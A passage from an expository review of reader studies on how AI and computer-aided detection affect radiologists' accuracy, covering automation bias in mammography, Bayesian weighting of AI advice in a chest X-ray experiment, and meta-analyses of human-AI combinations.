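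Gilbert and colleagues also argued that missing prompts had not misled the readers, because the readers recalled 29 cancers that had no correct prompt. The 29 recalls do not show this, because the readers did not recall another 164 such cancers, and nobody knows how many of those they would have recalled without the aid.

### Where readers look

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten NHS readers with a median of 14 years' experience interpreted 60 mammograms without AI while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a current AI product. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy women with false prompts.

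On the cancers that the AI missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. In one respect, this is stronger evidence of harm than the 2004 comparison, because the same people read with and without the AI, so differences between two groups cannot explain the drop. But every reader worked without the AI first, so anything else that changed between the two sessions may also have contributed.

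Specificity on the falsely prompted mammograms rose from 21% to 39%, so the readers became less willing to recall women in both groups. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a threshold strict enough to produce this rise would lower sensitivity on the missed cancers from 71% to about 51%. Other causes would then account for the remaining 12 points of the 32-point drop. The readers' results on the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly can be used to check this explanation, because a generally stricter threshold would lower recall on those too.

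False prompts made readers recall fewer healthy women, which is odd because Alberdi and colleagues had found in the British trial that false prompts raised suspicion of the marked areas. The scores attached to the newer prompts may explain the difference. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI placed three prompts, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without the AI, and two did with it. A score of 10% might well reassure a reader who already finds a spot worrying.

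The eye-tracking results suggest that readers searched a little less when the AI missed a cancer. On these cases, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, or about one fewer every half minute. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that correct AI output did not change fixations, and that the researchers interpreted the reduction as less search effort. One fewer fixation matters if it would have landed on the cancer, but an average over the whole mammogram cannot show this.

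An earlier eye-tracking study supports this explanation only in part. Jessie Gommers and colleagues had 12 radiologists read examinations from 150 women, half of them with cancer. AI improved the radiologists' overall accuracy, with no evidence of a difference in sensitivity, specificity or reading time, according to Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes*. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that they spent more time on areas the AI had flagged and less on the rest of the breast. But they covered as much of the image as they did without AI, according to *Sharper Screening* (2025). Readers using AI may therefore look more briefly at unmarked tissue without skipping it.

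### Why a reader misses an unmarked cancer

A reader may miss a cancer that the computer did not mark because she never looks at it, or because she looks, feels unsure and takes the missing prompt as a sign that the spot is harmless. She may also have begun to require stronger evidence before calling any case abnormal, or prompts on harmless tissue may have distracted her.

In the 2004 experiments, computer aid reduced readers' detection of cancer more on mammograms with no prompts than on those with prompts in the wrong place. This is evidence against distraction as the main cause, since distraction should do the most harm where prompts are misplaced. The mammograms with no prompts also showed harder cancers, so distraction could still play some part, but it cannot explain the losses on those mammograms.

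A general change in the threshold for recall should affect marked cancers and healthy women as well as unmarked cancers. The 2004 figures fit this fairly well, except that readers missed more unmarked cancers than such a change would explain. Less searching and false reassurance could each have caused the extra misses, and recall decisions alone cannot distinguish them. Researchers could do so by using eye-tracking to record whether readers looked at the cancer. Fewer looks at the cancer would suggest less searching, while long looks followed by no recall would suggest false reassurance.

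Another test is to show readers the advice only after they have finished their own reading, so that any effect it has cannot come from shortening their search. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI output. When the AI output came second, the radiologists switched from a correct first impression to the AI's wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

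Incorrect advice can also do harm when radiologists believe it comes from a colleague. Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022), in *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, showed radiologists a random number before each mammogram and told them it was a colleague's estimate of the chance of cancer. In the second of two experiments, with 15 radiologists, the area under the ROC curve was 0.48 with the number and 0.71 without it. Unlike in a reading room, the radiologists had to enter their own estimate before they saw the mammogram, which probably strengthened their attachment to the number.

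Readers seem to revise their assessments after seeing AI output for more than one reason. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), some trainee radiologists who changed a BI-RADS category said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and a similar share said that they trusted it more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason they gave. People are not always right about why they changed their minds, but here useful correction and simple deference both led to changes of category.

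### When it is reasonable to rely on silence

It can be rational to treat a missing prompt as reassuring. Suppose an aid places no prompts on 20% of mammograms from healthy women and 8% of those from women with cancer, roughly the proportions in the British trial. A mammogram without prompts is then 2.5 times as common among healthy women as among women with cancer. If a reader thinks a faint shadow has a 10% chance of being cancer, the absence of any prompt should lower her estimate to about 4%, provided that the aid detects this kind of shadow at least as well as it detects cancers in general. She might reasonably decide not to recall the woman.

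Readers who rely on the absence of computer marks also recall fewer healthy women. On unmarked mammograms in the 2004 experiments, aided readers recalled 6% of healthy women, compared with 12% for unaided readers, but they also recalled only 21% of cancers, compared with 46%. If the same changes occurred among 10,000 screened women, of whom 90 had cancer, readers would miss about two more cancers and avoid about 120 unnecessary recalls. Missing one more cancer for every 60 recalls avoided might seem tolerable, given that England's programme recalls about three healthy women for every cancer it finds. The benefit would be smaller in ordinary screening, where readers recall far fewer healthy women. If the recall rate for healthy women with unmarked mammograms fell from 3% to 1.5%, readers would avoid only about 30 recalls while missing the same two cancers.

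Alberdi and colleagues similarly cite research on warning systems showing that ignoring a hazard because no alarm sounded can do more good than harm, depending on the circumstances. But readers need to know those circumstances. In each 60-case set of the trial, one or two cancers and between six and 11 healthy cases had no prompts. In the 2004 set, nine cancers and 18 healthy cases had none. Mammograms without prompts were therefore about twice as likely to show cancer as readers would have expected from experience. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the aid had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought its prompts had been more useful.

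The argument also depends on the reader having searched the image properly. A woman's 10% chance of cancer comes from what the reader saw on the image. A reader who expects the aid to catch everything and stops searching early has no independent estimate to combine with the fact that the aid marked nothing.

### Changing how readers get the advice

One proposal is to show the aid's findings only on request. In *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (2010), readers clicked on a spot that worried them, and the software showed its mark and suspicion score for that spot only, if it had one. False prompts elsewhere therefore could not distract readers, and readers could not see at a glance that a mammogram had no marks. However, the software could not alert them to a cancer they had overlooked.

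The study included 40 cancers that the original readers had missed. Average sensitivity rose from 25.1% to 34.8%, measured at false-positive rates below 10%, and reading time did not change significantly. Sensitivity rose by 14 points among the five participants who were not radiologists and by about 4 among the four radiologists, one of whom did worse. A simple weighted average of each radiologist's scores and the software's would have raised the radiologists' sensitivity by about 8 points, so they did not use all the information available to them. No group read the same cases with ordinary prompts, and the software missed only seven of the cancers, so it is uncertain whether the method protects readers from the software's errors. A reader who clicks on a cancer and sees no mark may still be falsely reassured.

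Hiding the AI's suggestions behind a button offers little protection against incorrect advice on its own. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also showed suggestions only when the radiologist asked for them. The radiologists asked in 84% of tasks, and they rated only 28% of breasts correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The button revealed a complete answer, whereas the 2010 system required the reader to find something suspicious first.

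Pesapane and colleagues found little benefit from showing radiologists the AI's advice only after they had formed a first opinion. Radiologists followed the AI's wrong advice in 36.1% of manipulated cases when they saw it first, and gave up a correct first impression in 33.9% when they saw it second. These rates are not fully comparable, because a radiologist who sees the AI first may make a mistake that she would have made anyway. With 180 cases in each condition, the data are also compatible with a protective effect of 10 percentage points. Telling readers to look at the films first may not be enough, since readers in the 2004 experiment were told to do so and still did worse than the unaided group.

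The evidence on explanations conflicts. Pesapane and colleagues found that highlighting the parts of the image that influenced the AI cut both error rates to about 17%. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant difference between radiologists who had such a heat map, those who also had a chart of contributing features, and those who had neither. However, a radiologist had drawn their heat maps by hand, and participants looked at the charts for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases, so the study was a weak test of detailed explanations. Pesapane's study had only six radiologists, too few to settle the question. Explanations also seem more useful for false alarms than for missed cancers. A heat map can show that the AI reacted to a harmless fold of tissue, but it will not draw attention to a cancer that the AI missed.

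General warnings about AI have done little to reduce errors. In Rezazade Mehrizi's experiment, radiologists first watched a video about the failings of medical AI, its strengths, or both. Error rates did not differ significantly between the groups. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a study of chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. These results might be expected if the difficulty lies in knowing which advice to reject, since a reader who learns that an aid misses one cancer in four still does not know which unmarked mammograms contain cancer.

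Warnings about individual cases might work better. According to RSNA, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output and teaching users how the system reasons. The AI in Taib and colleagues' study already put scores on its prompts, but a cancer without a prompt has no score. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that indicates how reliable its own interpretation of a mammogram is, with a sensitivity of 93%. Such a system could in principle warn a reader about a mammogram without prompts, but we can't infer from its accuracy whether she would search that mammogram more carefully, or search the others less.

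Taib and colleagues would rather manufacturers reduced missed cancers than false prompts, since readers seem able to dismiss false prompts. Lowering the software's threshold would reduce misses but add prompts. Their readers took a median of 34 seconds on cases with at least four prompts and 25 seconds on cases with none. Mammograms without prompts would also become rarer and less likely to contain cancer, which would give readers more reason to trust the absence of prompts, including on the few cancers that the software still missed.

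## Experiments that record radiologists' probabilities

A recall decision shows only whether a reader's suspicion was above or below her threshold. If her estimate of the chance of cancer falls from 80% to 40% after she sees an aid's advice, she may recall the woman both times, so her decisions will not show the change. If she states the probability, researchers can measure how far it moved and compare it with the probability given by Bayes' rule, the correct way to combine the evidence. If she also makes a decision, they can tell whether the advice changed her belief or her willingness to act on it. The 2004 experiments on cancers that the ImageChecker had missed could not separate these two effects.

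### Bayes' rule and overlapping evidence

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of disease by a likelihood ratio, which is the frequency of the aid's output among patients with the disease divided by its frequency among those without it. If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, the odds are 5 to 995. If an aid flags 95% of women with cancer and 5% of those without it, the likelihood ratio of a flag is 95/5 = 19. A flagged woman's odds are then 95 to 995, a probability of 8.7%.

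In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (Branch, Williams and colleagues, 2022), 28 radiologists answered problems of this kind about imaginary aids, without seeing any mammograms. Their answers were on average 30 percentage points too high and did not vary significantly with how common cancer was. They also overestimated the risk after a negative result, even when the aid flagged every cancer and the correct answer was therefore zero. But only three of them specialised in mammography, each had just a few minutes, and some of the imaginary aids flagged 95% of healthy women. The study is therefore weak evidence of how large the error would be in a reading room.

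A reader with an image in front of her has a harder calculation to do, because she has already seen much of what the aid responds to. Suppose that 15% of patients have a certain lung abnormality, and that the AI's probabilities are accurate, so 30% of the patients to whom it gives a probability of 30% have the abnormality. An output of 30% is then 2.4 times as common among patients with the abnormality as among those without it:

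(0.30 / 0.70) ÷ (0.15 / 0.85) = 2.4

A radiologist looks at an X-ray, puts the chance at 40%, and then sees that the AI puts it at 30%. If she treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence, she multiplies her odds of 40 to 60 by 2.4 and arrives at 62%.

But the AI analysed the same X-ray, so she should compare this patient only with others whose X-rays look equally suspicious to her. Of 100 such patients, 40 have the abnormality. The AI usually gives a figure higher than 30% when the abnormality is present, so suppose it gives 30% to only 8 of those 40 but to 18 of the other 60. Of these 26 patients, 8 (31%) have the abnormality. The AI's 30% is high for patients in general but low for patients whose X-rays look this suspicious to a radiologist. She should therefore lower her estimate from 40% to 31%, whereas double counting would raise it to 62%.

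### The chest X-ray experiment

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working paper first issued in 2023, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested how 227 professional radiologists make such revisions. The cases came from 324 past patients of Stanford's health system. The AI was CheXpert, a deep-learning model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each possible finding on a list.

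Agarwal and colleagues varied whether radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never used. Radiologists moved a slider to state the probability of each possible finding. For each finding they had not ruled out, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Beforehand, they saw 50 example X-rays with the AI's output and had to pass a comprehension test.

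The experiment used three designs:

| Design | Radiologists | Patients per radiologist | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60, each read once | Different patients with and without the AI |
| 2 | 33 | 60, each read four times | Same patients in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart |
| 3 | 35 | 50, each read twice | Same patients, always without the AI first |

Design 1 avoids any memory of earlier readings, but it cannot show how one radiologist revises her opinion of one patient. Designs 2 and 3 can, and they also let researchers count aided and hindered decisions. In design 3, however, a radiologist may improve simply because she looks at the X-ray again. The washout in design 2 seems to have worked, since radiologists' answers moved towards an AI prediction on the screen but not towards one they had seen in an earlier session.

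In 2025, Moehring and colleagues published the data as Collab-CXR, and other researchers have since used parts of it. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) uses only the 4,770 readings from design 1 in which radiologists did not see the patient's clinical history. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) also excludes readings with clinical history, so that the radiologists and the AI have the same information.

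### An average of zero

The main analysis covered two findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (an abnormality of the heart or the centre of the chest). The AI was more accurate on these findings than 78% of the radiologists, as measured by the area under the ROC curve. An ideal combination of radiologist and AI would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

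A panel of five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai provided the reference answers, counting a finding as present if their average probability was above 50%. A radiologist's error is the distance between her stated probability and the panel's answer, so 30% for a finding that the panel considered absent is an error of 30 points. With only the X-ray, the average error was 22.6 points. Clinical history reduced it by 0.9 points, while the AI raised it by 0.3 points (standard error 0.4). An average improvement from the AI of more than about half a point is therefore unlikely.

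The radiologists' answers were about 4 points closer to the AI's predictions when they could see those predictions. With the predictions visible, their accuracy improved when the AI gave a finding a very low probability and fell when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range.

Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by what would happen if a radiologist gave the AI full weight and ignored its overlap with her own evidence:

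| She would move | Share of readings | Actual change in error with the AI | Change under Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right way, by no more than she should | 25.1% | −9.5 points | −20.8 points |
| The right way, but too far | 52.4% | +3.2 points | −1.0 points |
| The wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 points | −8.5 points |

Weighted by their shares of the readings, the actual changes add up to +0.2 points. The average of zero therefore combines a large improvement in a quarter of the readings with a smaller decline in the rest.

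Under Bayes' rule, the error would have fallen by about 7.7 points. Part of that fall would come from correcting radiologists who habitually state probabilities that are too high or too low, rather than from better use of the AI, because Agarwal and colleagues fitted the Bayesian answers to the panel's judgements.

### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

To describe how radiologists combined the evidence, Agarwal and colleagues used this equation:

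log(odds with the AI) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + *d* × log(odds without the AI)

Under Bayes' rule, *b* and *d* both equal 1, and the likelihood ratio accounts for what the radiologist already knows. If *b* is less than *d*, she gives the AI's evidence less weight than her own.

Agarwal and colleagues fitted three versions of the equation to designs 2 and 3. The first assumes that radiologists treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own, and the other two assume that they allow for the overlap. The first version fitted much better, with a misfit statistic of 3.3 compared with about 30 for each of the others. Its estimates were *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88. The weight *b* is close to the 0.285 that Kong and colleagues estimated for online workers, although the two models define the weight differently.

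With these values, the radiologist in the lung abnormality example would go from 40% to about 47%. This is much less than the 62% that full double counting would give, but it is still a move in the wrong direction. In the data, too, radiologists on average raised their probabilities when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, although by Bayes' rule they should have lowered them.

Underweighting the AI could not produce this harm by itself. If a radiologist revises her probability in the right direction but not far enough, any decision she changes would also have changed under the full revision. She misses some of the benefit, but the AI does not make her decisions worse, given the evidence she has. To be harmed, she must overshoot or move the wrong way, and neglecting the overlap between the AI's information and her own can cause both. Agarwal and colleagues also considered whether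 radiologists simply report the higher of the two probabilities, perhaps out of fear of liability. That would not explain why they lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent.

The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence that radiologists favour their own judgement. When Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the unaided probabilities to match how often findings were present according to the panel, the estimates became *b* = 0.60 and *d* = 0.64. With these estimates, radiologists appear to underweight both sources about equally. The version that ignores overlap still fitted best, though all three fitted far worse than before. None allows for a radiologist who accounts for part of the overlap, as Kong and colleagues' model of correlation neglect does. Agarwal and colleagues preregistered the experiment but not this modelling.

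If these estimates are right, simply urging radiologists to trust the AI more could make their answers worse. In the example, trusting it more without allowing for overlap would move the answer from 47% towards 62%, further from the correct 31%.

### Assigning cases to a radiologist or the AI

Agarwal and colleagues propose letting the AI decide the cases where its prediction is confident and giving most of the others to a radiologist who does not see that prediction. The policy balances the harm from wrong decisions against a cost of $10 for each radiologist reading. Agarwal and colleagues estimated from the radiologists' follow-up decisions that the median radiologist treats a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding.

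For airspace opacity, the best policy would let the AI decide almost every case if a missed finding cost less than $100. As that cost rises, the policy involves radiologists in up to 51% of cases, mostly without showing them the AI's prediction. The version of the policy with the fewest costly errors saves $4.90 per case compared with having a radiologist read every X-ray alone, and it also improves decisions. If radiologists followed Bayes' rule, the best policy would instead show them the AI's prediction whenever they were involved.

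The calculation covers one finding at a time, so it may exaggerate the savings. An AI could give a confident prediction that a patient has no airspace opacity but an uncertain one about the heart, and a radiologist would still have to open the X-ray. Radiologists would also learn that the cases sent to them are those with uncertain AI predictions, which would give them information about the hidden prediction and might change how they read. Agarwal and colleagues leave such responses to later work, along with the possibility that training or experience would teach radiologists to combine the evidence better.

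### Which radiologists benefit

In designs 2 and 3, researchers can compare each radiologist with herself. Agarwal and colleagues report that 48% of radiologists improved with the AI. That figure alone is weak evidence of individual differences, since about half would improve by chance if the AI had no effect on anyone.

In 2024, Yu and colleagues looked more closely at the differences among 140 of the radiologists. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* reports that they concluded AI helps some radiologists and hurts others. But they could not reliably predict who would benefit. Neither experience nor unaided performance consistently predicted a radiologist's gain, whether they measured performance by errors in the stated probabilities or by the area under the ROC curve.

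Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reexamined the question with all 227 radiologists and 15 findings. He converted each probability into a yes or no using a 50% cutoff and compared it with the panel's answer. Average accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it.

Martin measured two traits from the unaided readings. Ability is the share of correct answers. Calibration is how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches that share, where confidence is the probability she gives to the answer she chose. If she puts the chance of a finding at 20%, she is 80% confident that it is absent. A radiologist who is right 90% of the time is overconfident by 6 points if her average confidence is 96% and underconfident by 6 points if it is 84%. In both cases, her calibration score is lower than it would be if her average confidence were 90%.

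The idea comes from an experiment by Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026), in which online participants judged whether people in photographs were over 21. Less able participants benefited more from AI. Among participants of similar ability, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy benefited more, perhaps because people who know how often they are wrong are better at deciding when to take advice.

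### Measuring ability on other patients

Caplin and colleagues measured readers' traits and their benefit from AI on separate images. This avoids regression to the mean, which complicates the mammography reanalysis and could make less able readers appear to gain more even from a useless AI.

Because each radiologist had few patients, Martin adapted a split-sample method from Yu and colleagues. To analyse the change on patient 7, he calculated the radiologist's ability and calibration from all her other patients, and he repeated this for each patient in turn. An unlucky reading of patient 7 then affects the change but not the ability and calibration paired with it. The method does not remove bad luck that affects many readings at once. If a radiologist was tired throughout her unaided session, she would still look less able and seem to gain from the AI.

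Martin found that, among equally calibrated radiologists, those with ability one standard deviation higher gained 0.685 percentage points less from the AI. Among equally able radiologists, those with calibration one standard deviation better gained 0.493 points more. Without calibration in the analysis, the association with ability shrank to −0.339 and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). The coefficients imply a correlation of about 0.7 between ability and calibration, so the larger gains associated with good calibration partly offset the smaller gains associated with high ability.

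The directions were the same in every subsample, but many of the estimates were too imprecise to stand alone:

| Readings analysed | Radiologists | Change in gain per standard deviation of ability | Change in gain per standard deviation of calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 227 | −0.685 (p = 0.005) | +0.493 (p = 0.026) |
| Design 1 | 159 | −0.748 (p = 0.061) | +0.481 (p = 0.174) |
| Design 2 | 33 | −0.412 (p = 0.004) | +0.153 (p = 0.302) |
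| Design 3 | 35 | −0.697 (p = 0.052) | +0.812 (p = 0.009) |
| With clinical history | 227 | −0.509 (p = 0.032) | +0.263 (p = 0.239) |
| Subsample resembling that of Yu and colleagues | 140 | −0.431 (p = 0.195) | +0.337 (p = 0.246) |

The association with calibration is the less certain of the two. It is strongest in design 3, where radiologists always took a second look at the X-ray when they saw the AI's output. It also depends on how calibration is measured. A radiologist who is overconfident about some findings and underconfident about others can have an average gap of zero. When Martin instead grouped the stated probabilities into ten bands and compared each band with how often the finding was present, the association was +0.363 and not significant (p = 0.238). He did not preregister the analysis.

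### Weaker and stronger readers

The results give some support to the claim that aids help weaker readers more, but little to the claim that they hinder stronger ones. A radiologist one standard deviation above average in ability is usually well calibrated too, so her likely gain is better estimated from the coefficient without calibration. That gain is about 0.2 points, compared with 0.9 for a radiologist one standard deviation below average. Only radiologists with high ability but average calibration would be expected to do worse with the aid, by about 0.2 points.

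Some association of this kind is likely even if an aid affects everyone's decisions in the same way. Suppose that it corrects 10% of every reader's errors and turns 0.5% of their correct answers into errors. A reader who is right 85% of the time gains 1.5 percentage points and loses 0.4, for a net gain of 1.1. A reader who is right 98% of the time gains 0.2 and loses 0.5, for a net loss of 0.3, because she makes so few errors that the aid can correct. To show that better readers handle advice differently, researchers would have to compare these two rates between better and weaker readers.

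Martin's measure of accuracy is also a poor guide to missed disease. The panel judged most of the 15 findings to be rare, and a radiologist who answered "absent" every time would have been right about 94% of the time, more often than the actual radiologists were. Differences in ability therefore probably reflect false alarms more than missed findings. In the mammography reanalysis, the six most able readers lost sensitivity on cancers that at least half the readers missed. Martin did not separate difficult cases from easy ones, so his results are not evidence for or against that loss.

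### A panel's opinion as the right answer

The radiologists knew that no patient's care depended on their answers. This may not have mattered much, because they were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the X-rays at Stanford, and a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. But the weights that radiologists gave to CheXpert may not apply to mammograms, because chest radiologists look for many findings, several of them common, while screening readers look for one rare disease.

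The choice of reference matters more. There is no definitive test for most of these findings, and on about 30% of the judgements for the two main findings, the panel's average probability was not statistically distinguishable from 50%. Agarwal and colleagues tried several alternative references. When they used the panel's average probability instead of a yes or no, the AI reduced the radiologists' error by 0.6 points. When they used what the other participants concluded from the X-ray alone, the AI increased the error by 1.9 points, and the AI itself was more accurate than only 48% of the radiologists. This reference is biased against the AI, because a radiologist who moves towards the AI's prediction tends to move away from what the other participants concluded without it.

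The Mount Sinai panel also worked without the AI. If CheXpert correctly detected something the five specialists overlooked, the analysis would count its output as an error, and a radiologist who changed her mind because of it would appear to have been misled.

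## Pooled results across studies

Most reader studies include too few readers and cases to measure a modest effect precisely. A meta-analysis can estimate the average effect more precisely by combining many studies and giving more weight to the more precise ones, but the estimate depends heavily on what the researchers compare the aided reader with.

### A gain and a loss from the same experiments

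Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 in which people and AI worked on a task together. An experiment had to report how well the people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together, as well as the number of participants and enough information to calculate how much their scores varied. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 results.

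Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common scale, Hedges' *g*:

*g* = correction × (average score together − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation describes how much participants' scores differ. The correction is slightly below 1 and matters only in small experiments. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

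Suppose that readers alone are right on 80% of cases, an aid alone on 88%, and readers with the aid on 85%, and that the scores have a standard deviation of 8 points. Readers with the aid score 5 points higher than readers alone, so *g* is 5/8, or 0.63 before the correction. The same 85% is 3 points lower than the score of the aid alone, so *g* for that comparison is −0.38.

In the pooled results, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), which Vaccaro and colleagues call "human augmentation". But they did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07), so on average there was no "human-AI synergy".

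These figures cannot be converted into a number of cancers found, because *g* also depends on how much the readers vary. If the readers in the example had varied less, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the same 5-point gain would have given a *g* of 1.25.

The AI alone did better than the people alone in 249 of the 370 results. In those, people and AI together beat the people (*g* = 0.74) but fell short of the AI (−0.54). In the other 121, where the people were better, the pair did better than either alone (0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of an experiment with an AI that was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. With its help, people's accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews rose from 55% to 69%, still below the AI's own score. Their accuracy at identifying birds rose from 81% to 90%, higher than either people or the AI achieved alone.

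Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Alternatively, people may give AI too little weight whatever its quality, which would reduce their accuracy more when the AI is strong. In the ChatBench data, Kong and colleagues estimated that giving the AI the right amount of trust would recover about 2.6 points of accuracy with GPT-4o and almost nothing with the weaker Llama. Both explanations could be true, and the pooled results cannot distinguish between them.

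The average gain over people alone, 0.64, is probably somewhat too high, because small studies tended to report larger gains, a sign that journals may have published favourable results more readily. The comparison with the better of the two is biased against the pair, because researchers can identify the better one only from the results. If a reader and an aid are both truly right 80% of the time, and each score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the higher score will average about 81.7%. A pair that is also right 80% of the time will then appear about 1.7 points worse. This bias shrinks when one of the two is clearly better.

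The loss also did not appear in tasks that involved images. In those tasks, the difference between the combination and the better of the person or computer alone was close to zero (*g* = 0.07, interval −0.22 to 0.36), and the gain over people alone was larger than average (0.84). The images included birds and satellite photographs as well as medical scans.

An updated analysis of generative AI found similar averages from mostly different experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results included the AI's performance alone, and in those, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than the better of the person or the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the team checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis excluded simple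 classifiers and rule-based aids, so it provides little evidence about CAD.

### Choosing the comparison

If the law or a programme's rules do not let an aid decide alone, the useful comparison in the example is with the reader's 80%, not the aid's own 88%. On that comparison, the aid adds 5 points. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this comparison where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation.

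If the aid is allowed to decide alone, keeping the reader lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points and takes up her time. A programme might still want to keep her, because accuracy gives equal weight to missed cancers and false alarms. Suppose the aid alone makes 12 errors in 100 cases (4 missed cancers and 8 false alarms), while the aid and reader together make 15 (2 missed cancers and 13 false alarms). If a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the weighted total is 48 for the aid alone and 33 for the pair.

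The programme could also divide the cases between itself and a person. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI classified the images on which it predicted it would be more confident than a person, and left the rest to people. Together, they classified 84% of the images correctly, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. But only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, and their average result was too imprecise to show a benefit. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, but those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

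A programme that already has two readers needs to compare one reader using the aid with two readers and arbitration. If two readers with arbitration would be right on 87% of cases, replacing one of them with the aid would lower accuracy by 2 points, even though the aid improves the remaining reader's accuracy by 5 points. If the two readers would be right on only 84%, the replacement would raise accuracy by 1 point. Neither pooled comparison includes a second reader, so the pooled results cannot settle whether the replacement would help.

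### Assisted reading of scans and X-rays

Meta-analyses of medical images usually compare aided readers with unaided ones. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 reader studies of chest X-rays, CT and MRI and pooled 23 of them:

| | Without AI (95% interval) | With AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
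| Sensitivity | 67% (58 to 74) | 79% (71 to 88) |
| Specificity | 82% (75 to 88) | 87% (82 to 91) |

Sensitivity and specificity both rose, so the improvement did not come only from readers being more willing to report cancer. However, there were concerns about bias in half of the 34 studies. Four had no washout period and let readers revise their first answers after seeing the AI's output, and another four did not report how they dealt with readers remembering cases. The typical study had only five or six readers. None used mammograms, and most of the test sets contained far more disease than a screening population does.

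Zhao and colleagues also pooled the aided and unaided results separately, which gives up the main advantage of reader studies. Differences in difficulty between studies widen both intervals, but they would largely cancel out if researchers first calculated the change within each study.

The 2026 meta-analysis *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* pooled the changes in accuracy across 20 datasets. AI assistance raised physicians' sensitivity by 13 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 17) from an unaided 73%, and their specificity by 2 points (0 to 3) from 94%. Sensitivity rose in 18 of the datasets, and specificity fell in five.

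The size of the effect varied a great deal between studies. *I*², the percentage of the variation between results that goes beyond what sampling error would produce, was 79% for sensitivity and 88% for specificity. The likely range of effects in a new setting is more useful to a hospital. The published variances imply that the true change in sensitivity differs between settings with a standard deviation of about 6 points. If these changes follow a bell curve, the 95% range for a new setting runs from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of 27. For specificity, it runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of 9. The narrow published intervals are for the average across settings, so a hospital can't use them to rule out a loss of specificity in its own readings.

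Differences between readers probably account for some of this variation. Two groups of junior readers each gained 26 points of sensitivity, while the most heavily weighted dataset showed a gain of 10. Experience matters in mammography too, though the gain doesn't always rise or fall steadily with it. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a reader study from Singapore, sensitivity rose by 4.7 points for junior residents, 8.7 for senior residents and 2.0 for consultants.

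### Earlier reviews of CAD

The pooled results for CAD in routine breast screening were much less favourable. Taylor and Potts (2008), in *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection*, compared each method with a single unaided reader, using ten studies of CAD and 17 of double reading. The journal version, *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*, gives the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no change:

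| Added to a single reader | Cancer detection (95% interval) | Recall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| CAD | 0.96 to 1.13 | 1.09 to 1.12 |
| Second reader with arbitration | 1.02 to 1.15 | 0.92 to 0.96 |

For a programme that finds 9 cancers per 1,000 women, the CAD interval ranges from about 0.4 fewer cancers per 1,000 to 1.2 more. If the programme recalls 40 women per 1,000, CAD would add about four recalls per 1,000.

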